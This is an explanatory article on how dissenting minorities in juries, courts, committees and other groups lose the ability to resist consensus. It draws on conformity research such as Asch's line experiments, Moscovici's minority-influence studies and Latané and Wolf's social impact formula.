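# How shrinking dissenting minorities lose their ability to resist consensus

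## What it means for a dissenting minority to shrink

A dissenting minority consists of the members of a group who privately reject the view that most of the group holds or expresses. The group can be a jury, a court, a church, a committee of scientists or a whole country. Such minorities often shrink as some members change their minds, some leave, the group expels others, and some stay but stop saying what they think. Social psychologists have studied these losses in the laboratory since at least the 1950s, and economists, legal scholars and political scientists have looked for them in the records of real committees and courts. Much of the interest is in how the losses affect the people who remain. A dissenter who had eleven outspoken allies last year and has four now faces the same majority with fewer means of resisting it, even if the arguments have not changed. The problem also arises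 at companies that build AI systems, where a few safety staff or board members may object to what everyone else wants to do.

Under this definition, dissenters can be people who have noticed a flaw that the rest missed or people who are clinging to a mistake. They can also be a majority. *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (2024), a modelling paper, describes a network in which most people privately hold one opinion but most express the opposite one. Dissenters in such a group outnumber everyone else and have no way of knowing it.

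A holdout is a dissenter who still refuses to agree after most others have agreed. Defection is a dissenter's move to the majority position, whether sincere or not. Departure is leaving the group, by choice or by removal, without adopting that position.

Dissenters can lose four abilities, not necessarily at the same time: keeping a private judgement while hearing that everyone else disagrees, voicing it, blocking a decision, and persuading others. A person can hold a judgement for years without voicing it. The power to block a decision depends on the group's rules. One juror can stop a verdict where the law requires unanimity, but one member of a committee that decides by simple majority usually cannot block a decision. To persuade others, dissenters need them to hear the objection and take it seriously.

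Justices on the US Supreme Court of the 1920s often kept some of these abilities while giving up another. In the 1921 through 1928 terms, 84% of the Court's published opinions were unanimous, but docket books show that the justices were unanimous in only about half of their cases at conference, the closed meeting where they first voted. *The Supreme Court Opinion as Institutional Practice* attributes the gap to a "norm of acquiescence", under which justices joined opinions they disagreed with. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, also found private disagreement behind public unanimity in the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888. Justices who acquiesced had kept a private judgement and voted on it in front of colleagues, but they gave up the published dissent and with it the chance to persuade lawyers and later judges.

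### Two reasons to yield

People give way to a majority for two main reasons: the others may know better, and disagreeing with them has a social cost. Deutsch and Gerard called these informational and normative influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and psychologists still use the terms. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person reports "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning expectations that bring good feeling when one meets them and alienation when one does not. To show that informational influence doesn't require social pressure, they imagined someone who judges by eye which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. That person may well reconsider, even though the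 instrument has no expectations to meet.

Their experiment adapted Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which the experimenter's confederates unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. The subjects were 101 students at New York University. Each judged two series of lines, and three other apparent participants gave wrong answers on 24 of the 36 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group, while those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92. Another version kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the five groups, out of twenty, with the fewest errors. Errors rose to 12.47, even though each wrong answer hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the fifteen students in that version mentioned, unprompted, feeling obligated to the other members.

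Deutsch and Gerard attributed the errors that students still made behind partitions largely to informational influence, since people judging alone make fewer. They probably overstated its role, because by their own account many students had not understood that the partitions kept the others from knowing whose answer was whose, so some fear of disapproval remained. The students' private judgement was also easier to protect than the error counts suggest. When students behind partitions first wrote their answers on a sheet that they signed and would hand in, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. Errors fell only to 3.90 when students wrote their answers on a pad that they then wiped clean.

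A more recent experiment measured informational and normative influence separately in the same people. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, asked 21 women to rate the shade of a square from 1 to 99, after three confederates had given answers that were sometimes about 15 points off. The wrong answers pulled participants 1.53 points towards the group when they typed their ratings privately, and 4.33 points when they spoke aloud. The private pull measures informational influence, and the extra 2.80 points in public measure normative influence. The difference between 1.53 and 2.80 was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to settle which influence is stronger. Both influences also appear, in different proportions, in older studies that Sowden and colleagues review. Conformity fell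 from 43% of trials in public to 12.5% in private in one of Asch's own experiments, and from 58% to 33% in a later one by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

Social penalties for dissent mostly produce compliance, in which people agree publicly but not privately, while evidence mostly produces conversion, a real change of private belief. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, describe conversion as giving up one's usual response for another without necessarily noticing the change or being forced into it.

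The psychologist Herbert Kelman tested this link in a 1953 study, which he recounts in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). Seventh-grade students heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their own views, then wrote essays. Some were pressured to side with the speaker through strong encouragement and an assured reward, while others had a freer choice. The first group's essays agreed with the speaker more often, but the second group's attitudes, measured by questionnaires before and after, changed more.

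Kelman later added a third outcome, identification, between compliance and full acceptance, which he called internalization. In identification, a person adopts a view to keep a valued relationship and sincerely believes it, but only while the relationship is salient. A dissenter who adopts the majority's view out of loyalty to a team has therefore converted, but may convert back on leaving the team.

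### Counting the dissenters

The size of a dissenting minority follows a simple count:

dissenters next period = dissenters now + recruits − departures − sincere conversions

Recruits are newcomers who already disagree with the majority, or majority members who come to disagree. Silence does not appear in the formula, because a person who stops talking has not stopped disagreeing. It matters for a second count:

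audible dissenters = dissenters − those who stay silent or pretend to agree

Suppose a group has 12 dissenters, all outspoken. Over a year, 2 leave, 2 change their minds after hearing good arguments, 3 fall silent, and nobody joins. Then 12 − 2 − 2 = 8 people still disagree, but the group hears only 5 of them.

Suppose an observer counts 12 people objecting at the start of the year and 5 at the end. The other 7 may have left, changed their minds or gone quiet, in any of 36 combinations. Resignations are usually visible, so suppose the observer also knows that 2 of them left. If the majority persuaded the other 5 who stopped objecting, 5 dissenters remain, all of them speaking. If those 5 went quiet without being persuaded, 10 dissenters remain, but the observer still counts only 5.

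The difference can decide a vote. Suppose the group has 30 members and needs two thirds of them, 20 votes, to act, so 12 opponents can block any proposal. If 3 of them fall silent and vote with the majority in public, the proposal passes a show of hands with 21 votes but fails a secret ballot with 18. If 2 other opponents also leave and 2 more change their minds, the group has 28 members and needs 19 votes. The proposal then passes even in a secret ballot, by 20 votes to 8, because a secret ballot recovers the votes of silent dissenters but not of those who left or changed their minds.

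Asking what the former objectors now say does not solve the observer's problem, because a defection may be either conversion or compliance. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, put this into mathematical form. Each person in their model has a private opinion and an expressed one, and other people see only the expressed one:

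expressed opinion = r × private opinion + (1 − r) × average opinion that neighbours express

Here r, between 0 and 1, is the person's resilience to pressure. Suppose 0 means complete opposition, 1 means complete support, and the neighbours' average is 0.9. Someone with a private opinion of 0.1 and a resilience of 0.25 will express 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7. So will someone with a private opinion of 0.7 and a resilience of 1. A firm opponent under pressure therefore sounds the same as a moderate supporter speaking freely. Economists and political scientists call the opponent's behaviour preference falsification, which means stating a view other than one's own because of social pressure. Private and expressed opinions also differ outside the model. Ye and colleagues cite research in which over a third of jurors in criminal trials would have privately voted against their own jury's decision.

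Silence is even harder to interpret. In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) argue that silence at work is more than the absence of speech. They also propose that observers misjudge employees' motives for silence more often than their motives for speaking up. This is a theoretical proposition, not a finding, but it seems right because a silent colleague doesn't give the reasons a speaker usually would.

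What happens next depends on whether the lost dissenters went quiet or changed their minds. Those who went quiet can speak up again. In the model in *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis*, a person whose public and private opinions conflict will return to the private one on meeting a single neighbour who expresses it. The 5 voices in the example could become 8 within a week without anyone changing their mind. Those who changed their minds will not come back that way, and if better evidence persuaded them, there is no reason to want them to.

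### Telling persuasion from pressure

Shrinkage is healthy when dissenters have seen better evidence. A doctor who doubts a drug's safety, reads a larger trial and drops the objection has done what a good committee member should do. Other people's opinions alone can also justify a change of mind. Deutsch and Gerard point out that people learn from birth to treat the perceptions of others as frequently reliable, and that when two people see the same thing differently, each will tend to re-examine both views. Two conditions seem important. The majority should re-examine its views too, so it is a bad sign if only the minority ever does. The others must also have reached their opinions independently. Agreement among eleven people who each checked the data is strong evidence, but if ten of them copied the eleventh, it is worth little more than one person's opinion.

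The obvious way to test whether agreement is only compliance is to let people answer in private, because compliance disappears when nobody is watching. Kelman showed this in a 1958 experiment in which Black college freshmen heard taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Some heard a speaker with power over rewards and punishments, and others heard a credible expert. Kelman then gave out three questionnaires, and the speaker would see the answers to only one. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only on that questionnaire, while those who had heard the expert showed it on all three.

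Real committees seldom offer such a clean comparison, but a rule change at the US Food and Drug Administration may come close. The agency asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult drug and device applications. Panel members used to vote aloud, one after another. From 2007 they voted simultaneously, and the share of questions with unanimous votes fell from around 45% to 26%. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the sequential votes were cast this way. These panelists may have thought the earlier voters knew something, rather than feared disagreeing with them. But a vote that only repeats earlier votes withholds the voter's own information from the committee, so even yielding for this reason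 can leave the group worse informed.

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou later went through the transcripts of 563 panel meetings for *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* and found that discussion had changed too. Members who could no longer wait to see how others voted asked each other more questions and raised a wider range of topics, which accounted for most of the fall in unanimity. Fewer of the drugs they recommended went on to have safety problems. The drop from 45% to 26% does not measure how many experts had been hiding their views, because some of the later dissenters had probably heard reasons to dissent that would never have come up under the old rule. The new votes were not secret either, since members' votes and reasons came out once voting had closed.

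Records of what people thought beforehand also help. The Supreme Court's docket books show each justice's position before the published opinion, but not why a justice switched. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) reports that in the 1934 to 1936 terms justices often changed position in major cases between the conference vote and the final one. A justice might have switched because a colleague's arguments persuaded him, or out of a habit of acquiescing after losing at conference, to which the article attributes the Court's high rate of unanimity. The justices' memoranda and letters are better evidence of why they switched than their votes.

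Interviews can recover some of those reasons, ideally once the person has left the group or the decision no longer matters, but people often report their own persuasion inaccurately. Moscovici and Personnaz had a confederate insist to 36 students that blue slides were green. None of the students admitted to having been influenced, although those who believed that the confederate spoke for a small minority later reported afterimages slightly closer to what a green slide would produce. Moscovici and Personnaz called the effect more suggestive than established, so it should not be relied on heavily. Still, an interviewer does better to ask what changed the person's mind than to ask whether anyone influenced them. In another of Kelman's experiments, some people accepted a new science-teaching programme because it served a value they held, and others because groups they admired favoured it. The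 first group tended to have more complex views of the programme and applied them more readily to other issues. A former dissenter who can name the evidence and say what else it implies was probably persuaded.

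## What happens to a dissenter who loses an ally

In some lesser-known versions of his line-matching experiment, Solomon Asch gave people an ally and then took the ally away.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the basic design. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two large cards. One card had a single line, and the other had three, one of them the same length as the first. The students called out, in seating order, which of the three matched. Only one student, who answered near the end, was a real subject. The others were confederates who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The lines they chose were wrong by at least three quarters of an inch, and people doing the task without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

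Asch tested 123 subjects this way, and on the 12 critical trials they went along with the majority 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never yielded. Harford points out in *The truth about our norm core* (2015) that only six yielded every time, while more than half answered correctly on at least nine of the 12. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article about how social psychologists present their classic studies, objects that accounts of Asch's work usually stress the yielding and pass over the larger number of independent answers.

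Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some who resisted were simply confident. Others had come to believe that the majority was right but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. Among those who yielded most, some had quickly decided that they were wrong, and others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many who went along suspected that the others were just following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but gave the majority's answer anyway.

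### One ally matters more than several opponents

Asch wanted to know whether the pressure came from the size of the majority or from its unanimity. Subjects gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities changed the rate little. It was 35.1% with four opponents, 37.1% with seven and 31.2% with fifteen.

These exact figures deserve some caution. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that Asch's publications give different numbers of confederates for the same group, with 16 in one paper and 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later. But Bond's meta-analysis, which combines 125 experiments with Asch's line task, gives the general pattern some support. When people answered publicly and face to face, majorities of three to seven had broadly similar effects, and the overall link between size and conformity was weak. Size seemed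 to matter more when people answered privately in separate booths, though Bond had only ten such experiments with majorities of two or more.

Adding a single truthful partner made a much bigger difference than adding opponents. The partner was either another real subject or a confederate whom Asch had told to answer correctly. Subjects with a partner made a quarter as many errors, or about 9% if the usual rate was 36.8%. They tended to feel warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they stayed independent.

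The partner might have helped because he was right or because he broke the majority's unanimity. To find out, Asch replaced him with a dissenter who was also wrong. In one version, the majority chose the worst of the three lines and the dissenter chose the other wrong line, which was closer. Errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's choice. In another version, the majority chose the less wrong line and the dissenter chose the worst one. Errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner, and nobody copied the dissenter. The majority was also less wrong in the second version, so the comparison doesn't show that extreme dissenters help more than moderate ones. Still, a plainly mistaken dissenter made it much easier for others to give the right answer.

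Vernon Allen and John Levine later found a limit to this. *Consensus and Conformity* (1969) compared an ally who gave the participant's own answer with a dissenter whose answer was even further from the participant's than the majority's was. Both reduced conformity on factual questions, but only the ally did on questions of opinion. This makes sense because an extreme dissenter on a factual question still casts doubt on the majority's answer, while someone with an extreme political view leaves a moderate dissenter just as alone as before. So a minority in a dispute about values can't count on just any critic of the majority to replace the members it loses.

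In *Social Support and Conformity* (1971), Allen and Levine also tested an ally whose poor eyesight made his judgement unreliable. He wore glasses with very thick lenses and failed an eye test before correctly answering questions about what the group could see. Participants still conformed less than those who faced a unanimous majority, although an ally with normal sight helped more. The ally with poor eyesight provided little evidence, so he presumably helped in large part because the participant was no longer the only one who disagreed. The advantage of the ally with normal sight suggests that people also treat an ally's answers as evidence.

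### Three ways of ending up alone

In the first of Asch's experiments on losing a partner, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. While the partner was truthful, 18 of the 27 subjects never yielded. When he defected, errors rose abruptly, and subjects then gave in about as often as people who had faced a unanimous majority from the start. Asch was surprised that standing up to the majority with a partner had not made subjects more independent once they were alone.

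The result also suggests that much of the earlier independence depended on the partner. In the basic experiment, people who resisted at the beginning usually kept resisting to the end, but only about a quarter of subjects were fully independent. With a partner, two thirds were, though over six trials instead of 12. Many of these people would probably have yielded without him, whatever they believed about their own reasons. Someone who counts the outspoken members of a dissenting minority may therefore overestimate how many would speak alone.

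When Asch questioned the subjects afterwards, their answers suggested that the partner's defection had a strong effect of its own. He therefore ran another version in which the partner left the room instead of changing sides. To avoid suspicion, the experimenter announced in advance that the partner had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after the partner left, but less than after a defection, and Asch wrote that the partner's effect "outlasted his presence".

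In the remaining version, everyone answered correctly at first. The others then gradually switched to the wrong answer until, on the sixth trial, the subject was alone. He almost always stayed independent while anyone still agreed with him, but conformity rose abruptly once nobody did.

Asch's subjects barely reacted as their allies joined the majority one by one, until the last one did. If the same holds elsewhere, a group of dissenters could lose most of its members with little visible change in how readily the rest speak, then fall silent after one more loss. But Asch recorded only public answers, and a minority's power to block a vote can shrink well before a dissenter loses the last ally.

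### Why defection hurt more than departure

When a partner defects, the subject loses an ally and gains an opponent. The extra opponent can't explain much of the difference between defection and departure, because in Asch's experiments on group size the error rate rose only from 35.2% with six opponents to 37.1% with seven. Isolation by itself can't explain the difference either, since the subject ended up alone in both cases, so the explanation must lie in how the subject lost the partner.

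One possibility is that the subject took his partner's defection as evidence against their shared judgment. The partner had apparently been seeing the same lines and judging them the same way. When he switched, the subject had a new reason to doubt his own eyes, and perhaps to wonder whether the partner had ever been a good judge. A partner who left for an appointment gave him no such reason, so the subject could still trust that partner's six correct answers and assume that he would have gone on giving them.

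The other possible explanation is social. When an ally defects, the subject sees that even someone who was willing to stand out no longer thinks it worth the trouble, and may feel abandoned or conspicuous. The subject has less reason to feel this way when an ally leaves with a good excuse, because that ally has not rejected anyone.

Asch could only infer that desertion mattered in itself from the subjects' comments and the difference in errors between the two versions, because he did not measure why subjects reacted as they did. The gradual version does not settle the question either. Subjects held firm until they were alone, which seems to favour the social explanation, since one might expect each defection to reduce their confidence if defections worked only by adding evidence. But one remaining ally may be enough to show a subject that his eyesight is normal, in which case losing that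 ally would remove an important piece of evidence all at once. Letting subjects answer privately after the partner defected would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The departure was also unusually harmless because the subject knew in advance that the ally was leaving for an appointment with the dean. It carried no information about the dispute over the lines and no threat to the subject. Asch's result shows that a departure did less damage than a defection under these conditions, but this may not be true of departures in general, since a colleague's resignation in protest or expulsion by the majority could carry such information or threats.

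### Whether the results hold up

The best-known failure to repeat Asch's basic result is a British study, *The Asch Effect* (1980), in which Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer reported that students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry gave the majority's wrong answer in only one of 396 critical trials. They called Asch's finding a "child of its time", a product of the conformist United States of the early 1950s. According to Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a set of teaching notes, they later found that young offenders conformed at a rate similar to Asch's when probation officers played the majority. Probation officers have real power over offenders, so the higher conformity seems to reflect the greater risk of dissenting, although the two groups also differed in many other ways.

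Perrin and Spencer were partly right that Asch's results reflected their time. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But it had not disappeared. They list experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal with results comparable to Asch's, as well as a Canadian one that found no conformity. They also calculate that the margin of error around one of Asch's early estimates was about ten percentage points either way, so replications would vary noticeably even if society had not changed.

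A large recent replication produced results close to the original's. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, analysed the answers of 202 people recruited on the University of Bern campus, each seated with five confederates. Participants who received only a fixed fee gave the wrong answer in 33% of critical trials, compared with 25% for those who also earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The average effect in Bond's 125 experiments was also large, with people facing a unanimous majority making more errors than people judging without one, by 0.89 standard deviations.

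Pressure from a unanimous majority is therefore well established, though its strength varies with the time and the people. But Franzen and Mader had no condition with an ally, and Bond excluded experiments without a unanimous majority because, he noted, conformity can more or less vanish in them. That is consistent with the findings of Asch and of Allen and Levine on gaining support, but it doesn't show what happens when a dissenter loses that support.

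The evidence on losing an ally is much thinner. Asch's 1955 article gives a sample size only for the version in which the partner defects. That version had 27 people, so the true share who would stay independent beside a partner could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Asch charted the errors after defection and after departure but reported no statistical test of the difference. The abrupt rise in errors after a defection is easier to trust than the exact size of the gap between defection and departure.

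### From a classroom to a real dispute

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch tested 123 white male students, with an average age of 20, in sessions of about 20 minutes. That was too short for anyone to develop the exhaustion that members of a long-standing minority feel, or their loyalty to each other. The confederates were also unusually mild, because Asch told them not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or pretend to be surprised by his answers. A lone juror, by contrast, may face eleven people who do all of these things.

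Most later experiments used strangers, and it is unclear how friendship changes the result. At one of Asch's three colleges, subjects often knew members of the majority. In *Differences in Conformity among Friends and Strangers* (1988), students listening for a tone in static conformed more to strangers than to friends. Bond and Smith cite a Japanese experiment with the opposite result. Friends may forgive disagreement more easily, but their disapproval may also hurt more. Losing a friend as an ally could be worse than losing a partner one has just met, but Asch's experiments can't show this.

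The most important limitation of Asch's experiments is probably that the answer was obvious. His subjects could check the lines for themselves, while real dissenters often argue about uncertain risks or about values. Franzen and Mader found that group pressure worked on political opinions too. For example, 72% of people said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates all said so, compared with 29% when the confederates all said no. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. In an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, offering money for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. This suggests that people who are unsure and want the right answer lean more on others, so losing an ally might weaken a dissenter even more on a hard question than it did with the lines.

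Strong moral conviction, however, may help dissenters resist. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) summarises an experiment in which 170 American students discussed torture in an online chat. Those who had a moral conviction about the issue were more likely to resist the majority, in public and in private. Some dissenters may therefore hold out after losing their last ally, much as a quarter of Asch's subjects held out without ever having one.

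## Why a shrinking minority persuades fewer people

Asch's experiments measured how a majority influences a dissenter, but a minority that hopes to prevail has to change the minds of people who outnumber it. Prislin (2022) recounts in *Minority Influence* that social psychologists long treated influence as flowing only from majorities to minorities, until the French psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that this could not explain how new ideas catch on.

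### The blue-green experiments

In 1969 Moscovici and two colleagues reversed Asch's design by placing two confederates among four real participants. The group looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each person named the colour aloud. All six had passed a colour-vision test, so the participants could not easily dismiss the confederates as colour-blind. In some groups the confederates called every slide green. In others, according to study notes from tutor2u, they called 24 slides green and 12 blue.

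In a handbook chapter also titled *Minority Influence*, Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) report that participants said "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent, 1.25% when they were inconsistent, and 0.25% in a control group without confederates. Even the consistent minority rarely won agreement, but it also seemed to have a private effect. When participants were later alone and judged colours that changed gradually from blue to green, those who had heard the consistent minority began saying "green" sooner than the control group.

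A 1976 follow-up compared minorities with majorities. When two confederates always said "green" to four participants, the participants agreed 10.07% of the time. When four confederates said it to two participants, they agreed 40.16% of the time. But only the consistent minority changed where participants later drew the line between blue and green.

Moscovici built his conversion theory on results like these. He argued that people who disagree with a majority worry about how they compare with everyone else, and can relieve the worry by going along in public. People who disagree with a minority don't feel this pressure, but if the minority keeps insisting, they start to wonder what it has noticed and check its claim against the evidence. This may convert them, though often only in private, because agreeing openly would make them deviants too. Consistency matters because it shows that the minority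 is committed. Every defection weakens that impression, even if the remaining dissenters are as firm as ever.

The claim about private change has held up only in part. Butera and colleagues review later tests that cast doubt on the afterimage experiment by Moscovici and Personnaz. One team found the same effect with majorities, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin noticed that the original blue slide let through a lot of green light. When he used a purely blue slide, the afterimages shifted the opposite way. The participants had probably just looked harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer.

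A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues covered 97 laboratory experiments on minority influence (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996, *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*). Minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, as Moscovici had predicted. But majorities also changed private opinions, which he had not predicted. A shrinking minority therefore can't assume that it is changing people's private opinions while the majority wins only public obedience.

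Minority influence is also slow. Nemeth (1982) observes in *Estabilidad de la posición de una facción e influencia* that it rarely appears in the first minutes of a discussion, when people are more likely to laugh at the dissenter. In one of her mock trials, a participant threatened to hurt a confederate who favoured low damages, to show him what "pain and suffering" meant. If the minority persists, one member of the majority may waver and others may follow, but a minority that keeps losing members may not last long enough for this to happen.

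### What each lost member costs

Bibb Latané and Sharon Wolf thought that majorities and minorities influence people in the same way and differ only in how much. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, give this formula:

I = s × N^t

Here I is the group's impact on the person it is trying to influence, and N is the number of people in the group. The constant s is the impact one person would have alone, which depends on that person's strength (such as status or ability) and immediacy (closeness in space or time). The exponent t is less than 1, so each extra person adds less impact than the one before.

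When Latane and Wolf reanalysed an experiment with minorities of different sizes, an exponent of 0.5 fitted the results slightly better than a straight line did. With that exponent, influence grows with the square root of the minority's size:

| Dissenters | Predicted influence | Share of the original influence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 × s | 100% |
| 2 | 1.41 × s | 71% |
| 1 | 1.00 × s | 50% |

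A minority's influence falls more slowly than its membership, but each departure reduces it by more than the one before. Going from four dissenters to three reduces influence by 0.27 × s, going from two to one reduces it by 0.41 × s, and losing the last dissenter removes all that remains.

Dissenters who defect also enlarge the majority, which this calculation leaves out. Latane and Wolf propose that people feel less pressure from outsiders when more people are on their side. On this view, a minority's influence on majority members depends on its impact divided by the majority's. Suppose a group of 12 has four dissenters, all members are equally strong, and the exponent is 0.5 for both sides. The ratio is √(4/8), or 0.71. If three dissenters leave the group, it falls by half, to √(1/8), or 0.35. If they join the majority instead, it falls by 57%, to √(1/11), or 0.30.

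These numbers are illustrative and could be far off. The exponent comes from an experiment in which participants answered aloud, so whenever one of them agreed with the minority, the minority effectively grew. Bond adds that such curves, at least for majorities, are hard to tell from a straight line once two or more people exert influence. If influence were simply proportional to numbers, a minority that shrank from four to one would lose three quarters of its influence.

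The formula may also overestimate the influence of lone dissenters. *The Impact of Varying Argument Quality and Minority Size on Minority Influence* (Limon, 2000) cites research by Moscovici in which one dissenter facing three people had no significant effect, but two dissenters facing four people did. The ratio of dissenters to majority members also differed, but the result fits the common finding that a minority usually needs at least two people to persuade anyone.

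A smaller minority also has fewer people to argue its case. Nemeth recorded 37 six-person mock juries, each initially split 4–2, and counted the comments favouring each verdict. The balance of comments predicted nearly every verdict, regardless of who made them. To match the majority's number of comments, each of the two dissenters had to speak twice as often as each of their four opponents. In a group of 12, four dissenters would also have to speak twice as often as each opponent, but a lone dissenter would have to speak 11 times as often. Persuasion may partly explain the balance of comments, though, because people who change sides start arguing for their new position.

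### Advantages of being few

Latane and Wolf reanalysed an experiment from *Increasing the Size of the Minority: Some Gains and Some Losses* (1977), by Charlan Nemeth, Joel Wachtler and Jeffrey Endicott. One to four confederates joined a group of six real participants and called blue slides "blue-green". Minorities of every size had more influence than no minority. Three confederates had significantly more influence than one or two, but the influence of four did not differ significantly from that of any smaller minority.

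Participants liked larger minorities more and thought they were more competent and more likely to be correct. But Nemeth and her colleagues argued that a small minority attracts more attention, because its members stand out, and seems more confident, because they are taking a greater social risk.

Latane and Wolf accepted that dissenters could become more impressive by looking brave, but doubted that this would make up for their smaller numbers. In their formula, a lone dissenter would have to be twice as impressive as each member of a minority of four to have the same influence as that minority. Two dissenters would each have to be about 41% more impressive. Some people may manage this, but it seems unlikely that looking brave would be enough on its own.

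Limon tested both minority size and argument quality in 24 groups of students. The students discussed whether a graduate should join a promising new computer firm or a safer, older one. The participants all preferred the new firm at first, and two or four confederates argued for the older one, using either strong or weak arguments. On a 10-point scale, participants moved 1.72 points towards a minority of four and only 0.09 towards a minority of two. They moved 1.87 points towards the minority when its arguments were strong and slightly away from it when they were weak. The effect of size is less certain because members of a group influence each other. When Limon treated each group as a single observation, the difference between two and four confederates was no longer statistically significant.

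His results on perceived competence are more encouraging for small minorities. Participants gave two confederates with strong arguments the highest rating, 21.7, and two with weak arguments the lowest, 16.9. They rated four confederates at about 18.5 whatever the quality of their arguments. Perhaps people give a large minority some credit for its size but judge a small one by its arguments. If so, a shrinking minority should drop its weaker arguments first.

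People may also misjudge how many dissenters there are. Hofmann and Windschitl (2008), in *Judging a Group by Sampling Members*, showed students the opinions of 27 committee members one at a time, 15 for a proposal and 12 against. Students estimated an average of 11.6 opponents when all the opponents belonged to one church, and 16.1 when they belonged to three, which was more than the students' estimate for the majority. The difference in estimates changed what students expected the committee to decide in only one of two experiments. Still, a minority that loses all its members from two of three churches may seem to shrink by more than it actually did.

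### When people can see the minority shrinking

A minority of two may look quite different to people if it had ten members last year than if it has always had two. Most experiments cannot show this difference because, as Prislin points out, they present people with a single appeal at one point in time. *Minority Influence on Focal and Related Attitudes* (Gordijn, De Vries and De Dreu, 2002) reports three experiments in which a message came from a minority that was either growing or shrinking.

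The researchers measured how much the message made people think about the issue and whether it changed their attitudes on related issues, which the message didn't address directly. In an earlier experiment by two of them, for example, a message argued for a university entrance exam, and the related issue was the link between students' grants and their academic results.

The first experiment also compared strong arguments with weak ones. Psychologists often do this to find out whether people are thinking about a message, since those who pay little attention hardly notice the difference. When the arguments were strong, people had more thoughts about the issue if the minority was expanding than if it was shrinking, and their related attitudes moved further toward the minority's position. *Majority and minority influence* (de Vries, de Dreu and colleagues, 1996) suggests a possible reason. It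 argues that people examine a minority's message carefully only when it is hard to ignore. A shrinking minority is easier to ignore, so people may not examine even its best arguments.

In the second experiment, which concerned people's motives for joining, an expanding minority changed related attitudes more when self-interest was an unlikely explanation for its growth. This is sensible, because if ten homeowners turn against a new road that would run past their gardens, their opposition is weak evidence about whether the town needs it. By the same reasoning, a dissenter who changes sides after getting a promotion should harm the minority less than one who does so after studying the data, but the experiment did not examine motives for leaving.

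The third experiment replicated these findings and added messages from majorities. Growing minorities shifted attitudes on related issues, while majority support left them largely unchanged.

Comparing an expanding minority with a shrinking one does not show whether growth helps or shrinkage harms. For example, a message from an expanding minority might move related attitudes two points while one from a shrinking minority does not move them. If a minority of stable size would also have moved them two points, shrinkage explains the whole difference, but if it would not have moved them at all, growth does. Gordijn and colleagues report the expanding minority's advantage on related issues, so it may not translate into votes on the minority's actual proposal.

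Research on dynamic norms (norms people see as changing) suggests that growth itself helps a minority win people over. In a 2017 study by Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton, some café customers read that 30% of Americans try to limit how much meat they eat, while others read that 30% had started to do so in recent years. Customers who read about the change were about twice as likely to order a meatless lunch. Both messages gave the same percentage, so the rising trend apparently made the minority practice more attractive. However, neither message described a declining practice, and choosing lunch is much easier than publicly siding with dissenters.

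More direct evidence suggests that people argue worse after losing support. In *On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011), participants argued for their views among confederates, some of whom changed sides halfway through. Participants who gained a majority grew more persuasive over time, while those who lost one grew less persuasive. The researchers saw this both in video recordings of people speaking and in written arguments, which they also showed to an independent audience. But participants who stayed in the minority throughout also grew less persuasive, so constant rejection may cause much of the decline even when nobody defects.

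Nemeth suggests that when an ally deserts, as Asch's confederate did, the majority's position also becomes more credible and the minority's looks worse. If the defectors left because they had seen better evidence, onlookers have good reason to take the remaining dissenters less seriously.

### Whether to compromise

Dissenters who are losing allies may be tempted to compromise, and the rest of the group will often encourage them to. In a 1951 experiment by Stanley Schachter, group members directed most of their comments at a dissenter and rejected him when he refused to change his position. They were much kinder to a confederate who dissented at first and then adopted their view, but he had given up the position on which he might have influenced them.

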